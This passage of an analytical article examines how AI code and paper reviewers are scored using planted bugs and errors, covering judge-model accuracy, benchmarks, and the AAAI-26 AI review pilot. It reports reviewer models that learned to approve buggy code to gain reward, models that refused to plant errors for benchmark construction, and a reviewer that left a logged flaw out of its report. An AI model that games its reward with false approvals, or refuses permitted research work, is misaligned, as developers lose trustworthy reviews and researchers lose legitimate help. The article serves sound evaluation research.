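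Faulty record-keeping and unintended sharing or changing of data (much like the multiplied list in OpenAI's example) accounted for most of the bugs that Claude inserted deliberately. The accidental bugs covered more types, in proportions closer to those in human-written code, but they were harder to fix than either the deliberate bugs or those in human-written code. Claude Sonnet 4 fixed 41% of the accidental bugs, compared with 55% of the deliberate ones and 64% and 71% of the bugs in two collections drawn from people's code.

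The accidental bugs also made better training material, improving results by 2% with about half as much data. But Sonwane and colleagues trained models to fix bugs after being told what was wrong. A critic has to notice the problem unprompted, so the result doesn't show that accidental bugs would produce a better critic. The same limitation applies to *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), which trains one model both to insert and to repair bugs. The model gets the highest reward for inserting bugs that it can repair only occasionally, and its failed repairs become new bugs for it to work on.

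### How large the reward should be

Even with suitable bugs, the wrong reward can produce a useless reviewer. Bottman and Oblomkov (*Honesty Is a Race*, 2026) trained two small models to review short Python functions, half of them correct and half mutants. A reviewer received a reward of *b* whenever it called a function correct, even if the function was buggy. It received *r* for calling a function buggy only if it also supplied an input on which the function failed. Rewarding approvals without checking them imitates a common situation in which the available tests miss some of the bugs.

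Suppose the reviewer finds a working input with probability *p* when it tries. On a buggy function, reporting the bug earns *p* × *r* on average, while approving the function earns *b* for certain. Honest reporting therefore pays only if

*p* × *r* > *b*

One model had a *p* of 0.735 before training, so *r* had to be at least about 1.36 times *b*. When the reward for finding bugs was well below this threshold, the models learned to approve buggy code. When it was only slightly below, a model could still end up honest if its ability to find working inputs improved quickly enough.

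When the reward was too large, the two models instead failed to approve many correct functions. They approved only 45% and 52% of them when *p* × *r* was three times *b*, but about as many as before training when it was twice *b*. The range of rewards that work is therefore fairly narrow, and a test containing only buggy functions would not have revealed its upper limit.

### How developers score code reviewers now

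OpenAI's current code reviewer is part of Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, write that CriticGPT influenced its design but was not suitable for practical use. The new reviewer can read the whole codebase and run code, and its developers deliberately gave up some detection to get fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that wastes their time. They want the reviewer to make a comment only if its expected benefit is positive:

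*P*(correct) × saving − cost of checking − *P*(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose catching a bug early saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and the trust lost through a false alarm is as bad as losing another 10 minutes. A comment is then worth making if it has more than about a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug would save only 4 minutes, the comment isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right.

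Trębacz and colleagues score the reviewer in three ways. People rate its comments on recent changes to open-source projects. The researchers measure what share of problems it detects from a set that an earlier reviewer had found and people had confirmed. They also track how often programmers change their code after a comment, which happens 52.7% of the time. This rate comes from real work, but it is only a rough guide to precision, since programmers can ignore good advice or follow bad advice. It also doesn't measure how many bugs the reviewer misses.

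Public tests of code reviewers also increasingly use natural bugs, partly because planted ones can be far too easy. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), reviewers' scores fell by 92% on real code changes. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) uses problems that human reviewers raised, and AI systems found about 40% of them. In *CR-Bench-v2*, the best systems found about a third of the known defects, and Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8.1%.

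Newer models do better, at least on some collections of bugs. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) traced bugs in 98 open-source projects back to the code changes that introduced them. They gave each change to an AI reviewer without mentioning a bug, then had three judge models decide whether any of the reviewer's first five comments identified the known bug. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 five months earlier. On one company's private code, performance fell by as much as 25.5%, partly because finding the bugs more often required knowledge of the rest of the project.

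Yang and colleagues also separated bugs that human reviewers had caught from those that people discovered only after the code was in use in the project. Claude Opus 5 found 79.6% of the bugs that reviewers had caught and 64.2% of those discovered later. A rater had caught all of OpenAI's human-detected bugs, so a critic's score on them probably overstates how many overlooked bugs it would find.

Counting only the first five comments stops a reviewer from winning by listing everything, but it doesn't measure how many of those comments are wrong. *CodeReviewBench* (2026), which scores 25 review tools on real code changes, combines precision *P* and detection rate *R* into a single number called *F*₁:

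*F*₁ = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A tool that makes one correct comment and misses 19 other bugs has perfect precision but an *F*₁ of about 0.10. A tool that flags everything also scores badly, because its precision is low. The formula can give more weight to precision or to recall, and this choice substantially affects which tools rank highest.

A single *F*₁ score still depends on which bugs are in the test. Feng, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing SWE-Check*, used reinforcement learning to train a small, fast bug detector. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 on tests that resembled its training data. On other tests, it trailed Opus by 0.29 in *F*₁, down from 0.49 before training.

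## Benchmarks that plant errors in papers to score AI reviewers

Running a test suite can show that a planted bug breaks a program, but there is no such automatic check for whether an altered sentence makes a scientific paper wrong. A person or an AI model has to judge whether the alteration is an error, and later whether a reviewer's comment identifies it. Researchers who plant hundreds of errors in papers leave most of this judging to AI models because it would take people too long.

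### Building a benchmark

The usual procedure has six steps:

1. Choose papers that probably have few errors of their own.
2. Decide what kinds of error to plant.
3. Have a model rewrite part of each paper so that it contains an error.
4. Check that the edit went in properly and really is an error.
5. Give the altered paper to an AI reviewer.
6. Have one or more judge models decide whether any of the reviewer's comments identifies the planted error.

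Each step can distort the final score. If a model saw the original paper during training, for example, it may spot the change from memory. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) therefore used papers from ICML 2025, a machine learning conference, that first appeared online after January 2025. Zubeldia and colleagues used preprints posted on 22 April and 15 July 2026, later than the training data of every model they tested. A reviewer that can search the web could still find the original paper and compare the two versions, as Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) warn in *Beyond Imitation*.

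A fixed list of error types gives the tester control, but the types may not suit every paper. Zubeldia and colleagues could not plant mathematical errors in one astrophysics paper because it had too few equations. Xi and colleagues, who used no list, had a model extract each paper's main claims and then plant an error that would undermine each one. Teo and colleagues at first altered random sentences, but these ranged from central claims to minor details. They then had a model map how the statements in a paper support one another, so they could plant errors at a chosen distance from the main claims.

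Models are also unreliable at writing errors. Xi and colleagues found that models tended to make superficial or stylistic changes unless told otherwise, and sometimes refused to write false science. Even a suitable edit may fit badly into the surrounding text. Teo and colleagues asked people to rate 50 of their planted contradictions, and the raters judged that 34% did not follow coherently from the neighbouring sentences, although only 8% sounded obviously AI-written. A reviewer might notice the poor fit without understanding the science.

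Software can check that an edit is in place more easily than it can check that the edit introduces an error. Zubeldia and colleagues accepted an edit only if the original passage occurred exactly once, the new text differed from it, the citation labels were intact and the paper still compiled. One edit that passed was a remark that shorter distances between antennas "showed visibly degraded phase stability in our preliminary checks". It is an error only because the paper reports no such checks, and a reviewer could reasonably take it for an ordinary aside.

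Human checks suggest that most, but not all, planted errors are real errors. In Xi and colleagues' sample, people judged 53 of 59 errors planted by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 57 of 59 planted by GPT-5 to be valid. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a more cautious procedure for planting flaws in experiment proposals instead of whole papers. The procedure checks the facts extracted from a paper against the paper itself, and the proposal against those facts.

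Results also depend on how the tester words the request. Xi and colleagues asked models to find errors, while Zubeldia and colleagues asked for a referee report, in which a model may leave out errors it would have listed if asked. Some systems don't read the whole paper. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, a public website that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, reads only the first 15 pages.

### How far to trust judge models

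Judge models are fairly accurate at matching comments to planted errors because they have an answer key. Zubeldia and colleagues used a panel of three, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which voted unanimously 93.5% of the time. Unanimous judges can still be wrong, so one of the researchers also judged every case for one paper without seeing the panel's votes. The researcher and the panel agreed in 127 of 132 cases. In the other five, the panel credited a detection that the researcher rejected, so the detection rate for that paper was 34.8% by the panel's count and 31.1% by the researcher's.

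Xi and colleagues counted an error as found if a passage quoted by the reviewer was similar enough to the affected text, or if a judge model classified the two as matching. They compared this method with 253 decisions on which two human annotators agreed. It was wrong in seven cases, and in six of those it counted a missed error as found. Mistakes at this rate would raise a detection rate from 25% to 27%. Matching by passage also gives credit to a reviewer who quotes the right sentence for the wrong reason, much like the models in Mahmud's hardware test that rejected buggy designs without finding the bug.

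Teo and colleagues' judge, OpenAI's o3, was too strict instead. It correctly gave no credit in 99.9% of its decisions on unaltered papers, but it credited only 86.8% of the true detections by their own reviewer. At that rate, a reviewer that caught 80% of the errors would score about 69%.

Judges might also favour reviews written by models from their own company. Zubeldia and colleagues compared each judge's votes with those of the other two on the same reviews and found no sign of this, though the comparison would not reveal biases that all three judges share. A judge that misreads a few comments in a hundred is accurate enough to separate reviewers that are 20 points apart, but not to rank those two or three points apart.

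False alarms are much harder to judge than detections because there is no answer key for comments on an unaltered paper. The correlation between any two judges' votes was at least 0.90 when they decided whether a reviewer had found a planted error, but only 0.32 to 0.58 when they decided whether a general criticism of a clean paper was false. Nobody checked the judges' verdicts on these general criticisms against a person's, so the study's false-alarm rates are less certain than its detection rates.

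### Errors that undermine a paper's main claims

FLAWS, a benchmark that Xi and colleagues released in November 2025, has 713 pairs of a paper and a planted error. They started with 623 papers, for which GPT-5 wrote 9,154 errors and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 4,025. A fresh copy of the model that wrote each error then judged whether the error was too easy. If it wasn't, the model tried to find it in the altered paper, and the researchers discarded the error if the model succeeded. About 5% of GPT-5's errors and 32% of Gemini's survived all the steps, and the final set includes at most one error by each model in any paper.

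Xi and colleagues then told five models to look for errors and name up to ten suspicious passages, the most serious first.

| Model | Found with first guess | Within three guesses | Within ten guesses | Median number of guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 9.0% | 19.2% | 39.1% | 9 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner v3.1 | 5.9% | 16.3% | 35.2% | 9 |
| Grok 4 | 8.8% | 16.3% | 23.4% | 4–5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 12.6% | 21.5% | 5 |
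| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.6% | 15.7% | 19.8% | 4 |

Much of GPT-5 and DeepSeek's lead came from making about twice as many guesses. Within three guesses, the best and worst models scored less than seven points apart. The test included no clean copies of the papers, so we can't tell how many of the extra guesses were false alarms.

The scores are low partly because of the filtering. In the last filtering step, GPT-5 looked for the errors it had written and had not judged too easy. It found just over half, and the benchmark excludes those. It still found 31% of the remaining errors it had written when it was tested later, partly because the scoring had become more lenient and partly because a model's answers vary between attempts. Natural errors aren't filtered this way, so 39.1% probably underestimates the share of errors GPT-5 would find in ordinary papers.

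Errors already in the papers may lower the scores further, because a model gets no credit for naming them. Xi and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers to limit this problem, but Bianchi and colleagues' results suggest that most published AI papers also contain real mistakes. Xi and colleagues caution that some planted errors may be invalid and that the benchmark covers mainly machine learning. Their stated limitations do not include how closely the planted errors resemble natural ones.

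Teo and colleagues' Contradiction Benchmark, from October 2026, also includes errors that matter less to the paper's argument. It has 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI papers, and reviewers caught fewer of the contradictions that were further from a main claim. The researchers' own system, built on Claude Sonnet 4, caught more than 70% of those that directly contradicted a main claim, about four times as many as the next best system. Some of that lead came from the choice of model, since the competing systems used models from OpenAI. Systems with several reviewers got credit if any of them found the error.

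Teo and colleagues acknowledge that the contradictions they planted may not resemble genuine mistakes. They argue that unnatural wording should make the test easier, so low scores are still a bad sign. Consistent with this, all the systems did worse on withdrawn papers with natural errors, though most of those papers were in mathematics and physics, which the systems were not designed for.

### Flaws in a paper's reasoning

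A paper can also be wrong because its conclusions don't follow from its results. Dycke and Gurevych (2025), in *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, had GPT-4o-mini plant this kind of flaw in 133 papers on AI and language processing. It made three kinds of change:

- **Findings.** One paper found that its speech model did better than text-only models and earlier speech models. The altered version said that it "outperforms all existing models".
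- **Conclusions.** To a reported accuracy gain of 5%, the model added "an even greater improvement of 7%" that no experiment had produced.
- **Results.** In one table, ChatGPT's consistency score fell from 0.907 to 0.807, which was meant to leave the paper's conclusion without support.

Human raters judged that 90% of the edits they checked damaged the paper's soundness, but they often disagreed with each other about this.

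Dycke and Gurevych measured how planting a flaw in a paper changed each review's number of comments on soundness, share of positive statements and overall score. They did not check whether reviews mentioned the flaw, because they reasoned that a referee can't list every problem, but that a flawed paper should on average get a harsher review. As a control, they made harmless changes to the same papers, such as switching from American to British spelling.

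None of the AI reviewers that Dycke and Gurevych tested, including GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3 and several specialised systems, reacted significantly more to the flaws than to the harmless changes. To check that the method could detect a good reviewer, they also simulated one by adding a comment about the planted flaw to existing reviews and lowering the scores. For this simulated reviewer, the difference was significant on all three measures.

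This check is weaker than it seems because it simulates a reviewer that notices every flaw. A reviewer that noticed one flaw in ten, and reacted to those it noticed in the same way, would change the averages only a tenth as much. Noise could easily hide a change that small, because the harmless edits alone changed the reviews a great deal. Depending on the reviewer, only 27% to 57% of the distinct points in the two reviews appeared in both.

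Later results on the same material suggest that some reviewers do catch a modest share of the flaws. In *ProReviewer*, Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026) checked whether reviews of 115 of the altered papers listed the planted flaw as a weakness. Their system, also called ProReviewer, is a small 8-billion-parameter model that reads a paper section by section and logs claims it still has to check. In June 2026 it caught 27% of the flaws, about seven papers more than the best competitor, AI-Scientist-v2 running on the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which caught 21%.

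ProReviewer's advantage was largest on altered findings. It caught 24% of them, and no other system caught more than 12%. Its misses included inconsistent numbers and reversed causes and effects. In other cases, it noted the flaw in its log but left it out of the review. Greenhalgh said she had done much the same in her own report for the *BMJ*, but ProReviewer's log provides direct evidence of the omissions.

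Both studies tested the TreeReview system. It showed no significant reaction to the flaws when running on GPT-4o-mini, but named 19% of them when running on the large Qwen model. This is probably both because the newer Qwen model is a better reviewer and because checking whether a review names the flaw is a more sensitive test than checking whether its tone is harsher.

Dycke and Gurevych caution that their planted errors probably differ in distribution from the errors in real papers. They argue that a reviewer that fails their test will also fail on real papers, but that one that passes may not do well on them. The second claim is sound. The first holds only if natural flaws are at least as hard to spot as planted ones, and some planted ones are slight, such as a claim to outperform "all existing models", which many readers would pass over as ordinary exaggeration.

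### Missing text

Litvak drew the 100 errors in the psychology test from a list of 62 error types that was based partly on existing checklists. Models had immediately caught the first set of errors, probably because an altered statement usually contradicts something else in the paper, so a reviewer can often find it by comparing passages.

A deleted sentence leaves no such clash, so the reviewer has to know what a paper of that kind should contain and notice that something is missing. Litvak removed a statistical transformation that the analysis depended on from one paper, and the sentence explaining how the researchers had calculated their main outcome from another. Without that sentence, a reader can't tell whether the measure is valid, even though the rest of the paper may be true and consistent.

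| System | Month of test (2026) | Errors caught, of 100 | Comments on the ten papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | June | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | June | 66 | 704 |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | March | 60 | 421 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | March | 60 | 356 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 59 | 310 |
| Refine.ink | June | 57 | 305 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | March | 56 | 278 |
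| Claude Opus 4.8, thinking | June | 52 | 227 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | March | 42 | 203 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | March | 36 | 200 |
| Reviewer3 | June | 30 | 125 |

Refine.ink and Reviewer3 are commercial review services, and the rest are general-purpose models. Claude Opus 4.8 is newer than Opus 4.6 but caught seven fewer errors. It also made about a quarter fewer comments, so it may simply have been more selective. Litvak warns against drawing conclusions from gaps of a few errors, and notes that the models have been upgraded several times since.

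All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a paper's statements that the authors had registered their plans in advance and had reported all measures and all excluded participants. Without these statements, readers can't tell whether the authors ran many analyses and published only the ones that worked. No system flagged the omission. Models struggle with absences even when the task is much easier. In AbsenceBench, an earlier test that Litvak cites, models were given both the original and the shortened document and still often failed to identify what was missing.

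Litvak thinks a careful reviewer would certainly have asked about unreported measures. That seems right as an ideal, but many published papers don't say whether any measures went unreported, and a reviewer who has read many such papers may not think the absence worth raising. So missing an omission is less clearly a failure than overlooking a wrong number. Litvak had also not checked all 100 errors by hand, and says it is unknown how well they represent errors in real papers.

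### Error types and severity

Zubeldia and colleagues, writing in November 2026, planted 357 errors, about half in astrophysics papers and half in machine learning papers. Each paper had three altered copies with up to four errors each, each of a different type. A subtle error might be "affect" in place of "effect". A clear one might be a claim that a computation became 200 times faster when its time fell from 13 hours to 6 minutes, although a 200-fold speedup would have cut it to about 4 minutes. In a blatant one, an abstract mentioned 140 dwarf galaxies when the study had 14.

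The table gives average detection rates for all the reviewers except two that caught almost nothing.

| Type of error | Field | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | Astrophysics | 8.7% | 13.1% | 24.3% |
| Citations | Machine learning | 21.5% | 31.1% | 51.9% |
| Numbers | Astrophysics | 53.6% | 58.7% | 72.0% |
| Numbers | Machine learning | 57.0% | 69.6% | 71.1% |
| Mathematics | Astrophysics | 47.3% | 40.4% | 59.3% |
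| Mathematics | Machine learning | 54.8% | 58.5% | 64.4% |
| General | Astrophysics | 53.5% | 41.0% | 69.3% |
| General | Machine learning | 71.1% | 45.2% | 80.7% |

Blatant errors were the easiest to find in every row, but clear errors were not always easier to find than subtle ones. In the general category, the subtle errors included typos, which are trivial but easy to see. The clear ones included contradictions between the methods and the results, which a reviewer can find only by comparing two parts of the paper. Severity measures how much an error matters, not how hard it is to notice. Each figure also rests on only about 15 planted errors, so small differences mean little.

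Citation errors were the hardest to find, often because the evidence was in another paper. When an altered paper quotes a figure from earlier work as 16.5% instead of 14.3%, a reviewer has to remember the earlier work or look it up. Skepthical, a reviewer that Zubeldia and colleagues built themselves, always retrieves the cited papers it checks. It caught 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 26.7%.

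In machine learning, retrieval gave no clear advantage. Skepthical caught 53.3% of the citation errors, while three systems that had not looked up the cited papers caught 58% to 60%. The researchers suggest that the models' training had covered this literature better, and that more of the planted errors were obvious to anyone familiar with the field, such as a famous method credited to the wrong paper. A reviewer's score on citations in one field therefore does not reliably predict its score in another.

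### The effect of the prompt

When both models received the same one-sentence request for a referee report, GPT-5.5 caught 48.6 percentage points more of the astrophysics errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 52.8 points more of the machine learning errors. Zubeldia and colleagues then tried a prompt of nearly 6,000 words that explained what to check and how.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
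|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |

Gemini caught only 2.4% of the mathematical errors in the astrophysics papers with the short prompt, but 45.2% with the long one. It could evidently find many of these errors, but with the short prompt it had not treated checking the equations as part of writing a referee report. Claude Code, a coding agent that can run programs, behaved similarly: on the astrophysics papers, it wrote no scripts to check calculations with the short prompt and 21 with the long one. A low score with a short prompt may therefore reflect how a model interprets the task more than what it can find.

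A 471-word prompt that only named the kinds of error to look for achieved most of the improvement in detection, but in astrophysics it raised the share of false comments to between 17% and 27% for the three models, compared with 3% to 6% for the long prompt. The difference was much smaller in machine learning, where the long prompt also produced many false alarms. Across the leading systems, mathematical criticisms were the least reliable. The judges and automatic checks found 30% of them false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

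GPT-5.5 with the 471-word prompt also caught 68.9% of the astrophysics errors. Skepthical, which uses many specialised agents, caught 70.6%. The difference is not significant, but Skepthical raised far fewer false alarms.

In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (June 2026), Nguyen, Hao and colleagues found a larger benefit from dividing up the work. They planted errors in papers from eight subject areas, from econometrics to genomics. GPT-5.5 caught 59.8% of the errors when it read a whole paper at once. It caught 71.6% as part of OpenAIReview, a system from a University of Chicago lab (not OpenAI) that checks one passage at a time against a running summary of the paper. In OpenAIReview, Claude Opus 4.7 also improved, from 54.3% to 68.1%, as did the cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash, from 31.0% to 55.8%.

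The benefit was greatest for faulty reasoning and smaller for altered mathematical symbols, as expected if the summary helps a model connect distant passages. But dividing up the work doesn't always help. A system called coarse, which assigns sections to separate agents and then filters their comments, did worse than a single prompt with each of the four cheaper models.

Litvak points out that the best score in Nguyen and colleagues' study, 71.6%, is very close to the best score in psychology. This is probably a coincidence, since the psychology score depends on how hard Litvak chose to make the errors.

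### Reviewers trained on past reviews

Small models trained on human reviews caught very few of the errors that Zubeldia and colleagues planted. OpenReviewer-8B, trained on about 79,000 reviews from AI conferences, caught 1.1% in astrophysics and 1.7% in machine learning, its own field. The PaperAudit-Bench detector, another small open model, caught 2.3% and 2.8%, respectively. Both also missed nearly all the blatant errors.

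Model size can't fully explain why some AI reviewers catch so few flaws. Fang and colleagues tested four reviewers built on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The two trained to imitate conference reviews caught 2% and 5% of the flaws, while ReviewRL caught 17% and ProReviewer caught 27%. Only ReviewRL and ProReviewer had further training with rewards for technical detail and for criticisms tied to specific parts of the paper.

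A likely reason is that human reviews seldom point out a specific wrong number or equation. A model that learns to write like a typical conference reviewer will comment on novelty, missing comparisons and unclear writing, and may produce a convincing review without checking anything. A developer who judged this model by how closely its reviews resemble human ones could easily miss this, but planted errors reveal it quickly, even if they are not very realistic.

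### Pooling several reviewers

Different models miss different errors, so pooling their comments catches more. Litvak's best single system caught 71 errors, all the general-purpose models together caught 91, and adding the two commercial services brought the total to 93. Running the same model three times found nothing new. Refine.ink caught more of the errors that the best model missed than any other system did, but it cost about $50 per paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5.

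Nguyen and colleagues pooled six models inside OpenAIReview and raised the detection rate from 71.6% to 83.3%. This is a useful gain, but pooling would have caught more than 99% of the errors if each model's misses had been unrelated to the others'. Litvak's 11 systems would also almost never have all missed the same error if their misses had been unrelated, but they all missed seven errors in 100.

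The models therefore share many blind spots. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Baumann, Pei and colleagues that opposes using AI to write reviews, describes a related "hivemind effect" in real conference reviews, where AI reviewers agreed with each other too much. An editor who treats agreement among several AI reviewers as independent confirmation that a paper is sound will be too confident.

Pooling also increases the number of comments someone has to read. Litvak's 11 systems made 3,641 comments on the ten papers, or about 364 per paper before removing duplicates, and found 93 planted errors. Some of the other comments presumably identified real problems, but nobody has checked how many. False alarms are already the main complaint about single reviewers. When Nguyen and colleagues offered OpenAIReview to the public and collected feedback on 1,360 reviews, about 59% of votes on its comments were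 positive, and most complaints were about false or trivial criticisms.

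## The AAAI-26 conference: AI reviews tested on altered papers and in use

At AAAI-26, the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, every main-track paper that reached full review got an AI review, whether or not its authors wanted one. The public feedback on OpenAIReview, by contrast, came from people who had chosen to use it. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports two evaluations of the AAAI-26 system. Its developers planted flaws in published papers to see how many the system caught, and they surveyed the people who had read its reviews.

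### One AI review per paper

The conference received more than 30,000 submissions, about twice as many as the year before, and needed over 28,000 committee members. In less than a day, the AI system reviewed the 22,977 papers that entered full review. OpenAI paid for the AI reviews as a sponsor, at under a dollar each.

Every paper also had at least two human reviews in the first phase. The AI review was clearly labelled, gave no score or recommendation, and replaced no human reviewer. Senior committee members could read it when deciding which papers would advance to the second phase. According to AAAI's instructions, ordinary reviewers saw it only after a paper had been rejected or when its authors were responding to the reviews, so they wrote their own reviews without it.

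The system ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and worked in stages:

1. Software converts the PDF into text that preserves equations and tables, because the model misread these in the PDF alone.
2. The model examines the paper's story, meaning the problem, the claimed gap in earlier work, and whether the evidence supports the main contribution.
3. It assesses the presentation.
4. It checks the evaluations, such as the comparisons, datasets and statistics, and can run code to do so.
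5. It checks the correctness of equations, proofs, algorithms and tables, again with code if needed.
6. It searches the web for related published work to judge the paper's significance.
7. It combines its findings into a draft review, criticises the draft against the paper, and revises it.

A smaller model then screened the reviews for problems such as offensive language or clues to the authors' identities, and the researchers inspected the ones it flagged. The model was not given the papers, so it was unlikely to detect incorrect criticisms.

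### The SPECS benchmark

Before the pilot, the developers tested the system on specially made "test case" papers, some with mathematical or logical errors, according to AAAI's *FAQ for the AI Assisted Peer Review Process Pilot Program* (2025). SPECS, the benchmark with published results, came later. It is named after the five things the system examines: story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance.

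Biswas and colleagues had GPT-5.4, a newer model than the one that wrote the reviews, plant 783 flaws in copies of 120 papers from the previous year's conference, one flaw per copy. A flaw in a paper's evaluations might be a missing comparison or a misinterpreted result. A judge model credited a review only if the review named the specific flaw and the judge could quote the passage that named it. For comparison, the researchers generated reviews with a single prompt and no stages.

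| Kind of flaw | Number planted | Caught with a single prompt | Caught by the full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 153 | 35.3% | 67.3% |
| Presentation | 173 | 41.6% | 56.6% |
| Evaluations | 159 | 51.6% | 75.5% |
| Correctness | 144 | 61.1% | 76.4% |
| Significance | 154 | 26.0% | 44.8% |
| All | 783 | 42.9% | 63.9% |

The full system caught 500 flaws, and the single prompt caught 336. The system's stages helped most with flaws in a paper's story, where a reviewer has to compare claims with evidence that may be many pages away. They helped less with flaws in correctness, because the single prompt already caught most of those.

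SPECS includes no unaltered copies of the papers on which to check for false alarms, and some of the full system's 21-point lead may simply come from making more comments. The web search could also have found the original version of an altered paper.

The final review caught fewer of the significance flaws than the stage devoted to significance, which caught 53.3% of them. At least 13 flaws caught at that stage were therefore missing from the final review. Some of them may have been right to leave out, so this is not necessarily a failure.

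Two people independently inspected 35 of the planted flaws and agreed that 22 were real errors that a review should mention. They agreed that nine were too minor, and were split on the other four. Presentation and significance had the lowest share of any category, with both people judging only three of the seven sampled flaws in each worth mentioning. Two other people checked 40 of the judge model's verdicts, and both agreed with 39 of them.

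If the sample is typical, a reviewer that reported every flaw worth reporting and ignored the rest would score only 63% to 74%. The system's 63.9% could therefore be close to ideal if it caught the serious flaws and passed over the trivial ones, or mediocre if it caught about the same share of both. We can't tell which, because the published detection rates don't separate serious flaws from trivial ones. The sample of 35 is also small, so the 95% confidence interval for the share of flaws worth mentioning is wide, from about 46% to 77%.

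### What authors and committee members thought

The survey drew 5,834 responses, each about one review. Respondents rated from −2 to 2 how much they agreed with statements about the review. AI reviews did better than human ones on six of nine criteria. The table lists the five largest advantages and the three disadvantages.

| Criterion | Average rating of AI reviews compared with human ones |
|---|---|
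| Identifying technical errors | 0.67 better |
| Raising points the reader had not considered | 0.61 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the presentation | 0.54 better |
| Suggesting improvements to the research design | 0.49 better |
| Thoroughness | 0.48 better |
| Not overemphasising minor issues | 0.38 worse |
| Not making technical errors of its own | 0.22 worse |
| Not giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions | 0.11 worse |

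Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found concerns that a human would have struggled to catch, and 21.3% disagreed. But 49.4% agreed that it had missed points that a human would likely have caught, and only 14.0% disagreed. Only 13.8% said that the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

Overall, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026), a proposal for reforming peer review, gives these as shares of all 5,834 responses, but the question appeared only in the 2,009 questionnaires about AI reviews.

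Authors returned 575 of the questionnaires, so at most 2.5% of the papers had an author who rated the AI review. Participation was voluntary and unpaid, and people who were unusually impressed or annoyed may have been more likely to respond. Biswas and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection.

The comparison with human reviews has another weakness, which makes the exact size of the overall differences hard to interpret. Those differences pool authors and committee members, but authors supplied 65% of the responses about human reviews and only 29% of those about AI reviews. If authors had given every review a 0 and committee members had given every review a 1, AI reviews would have averaged 0.71 and human reviews 0.35, even though neither group rated them differently. The mix of respondents can't explain the whole result, because when the researchers compared the groups separately, authors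 preferred the AI reviews by a wider margin than committee members did.

Respondents also knew which review came from the AI. Authors may have been kinder to a review that made no recommendation than to one that recommended rejecting their paper. Hiding the source of each review removes the first problem, but studies of journal reviews have still had conflicting results. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) cites a study in which two editors, who didn't know the source of each review, preferred the AI's on five of seven criteria. It also cites a study of 119 *BMJ Open* articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did.

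### Comparing the two scores

The benchmark and the survey agree most closely on technical errors. In the benchmark, the system caught about three quarters of the planted flaws in correctness and evaluations, and its biggest advantage in the survey was in identifying technical errors. The SPECS results alone would suggest that this was a strength, but not that the system outperformed human reviewers, because no human reviewed the altered papers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites the closest human comparison, an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified an inserted flaw.

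Both measures also seem to show that the system was weak on significance. Its detection rate was lowest there, and the most common complaint in the survey's 320 usable written comments was that the AI misjudged a paper's novelty, significance and impact. But the low detection rate may partly reflect planted flaws that weren't worth mentioning. The complaint is also about whether a review gives each flaw the right weight, which SPECS doesn't test. SPECS gives a review that mentions a fatal flaw as the twenty-fifth of thirty points the same credit as one that opens with it.

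SPECS could not have predicted the survey's complaints about nitpicking and length, which ranked second and third among the negative themes, because an extra comment can raise a system's score on the benchmark but never lower it. A comment earns full credit even if it names a planted flaw that the human checkers thought too minor to mention, which is the kind of comment that annoyed respondents. A developer who tuned a reviewer to do well on SPECS could therefore easily make it less welcome.

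In *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026), a researcher describes seeing an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on one paper. Many journals require authors to answer every point. AAAI did not require its authors to answer the AI reviews, so a long list may have bothered them less than it would bother journal authors.

One could try to use the survey to check whether the 63.9% detection rate holds for natural errors. Suppose it does, two human referees each catch 30% of the flaws, as in the *BMJ* training trial, and all three reviewers work independently. The chance that only the AI catches a given flaw is then 0.64 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 31%. About 31% of AI reviews should therefore raise an important point that both referees missed if each paper has one important flaw, and about 68% should if each has three.

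In the survey, 34.4% of authors agreed that the AI review had raised important points that the human reviews omitted, while 37.6% disagreed. This result is consistent with the benchmark's detection rate if papers have about one important flaw each, but with a rate of only about 27% if they have three. Nobody knows how many important flaws the submissions contained, so the survey neither confirms nor refutes the benchmark's figure. Authors may also be reluctant to call a criticism of their own work important, and they could not report flaws that nobody had noticed.

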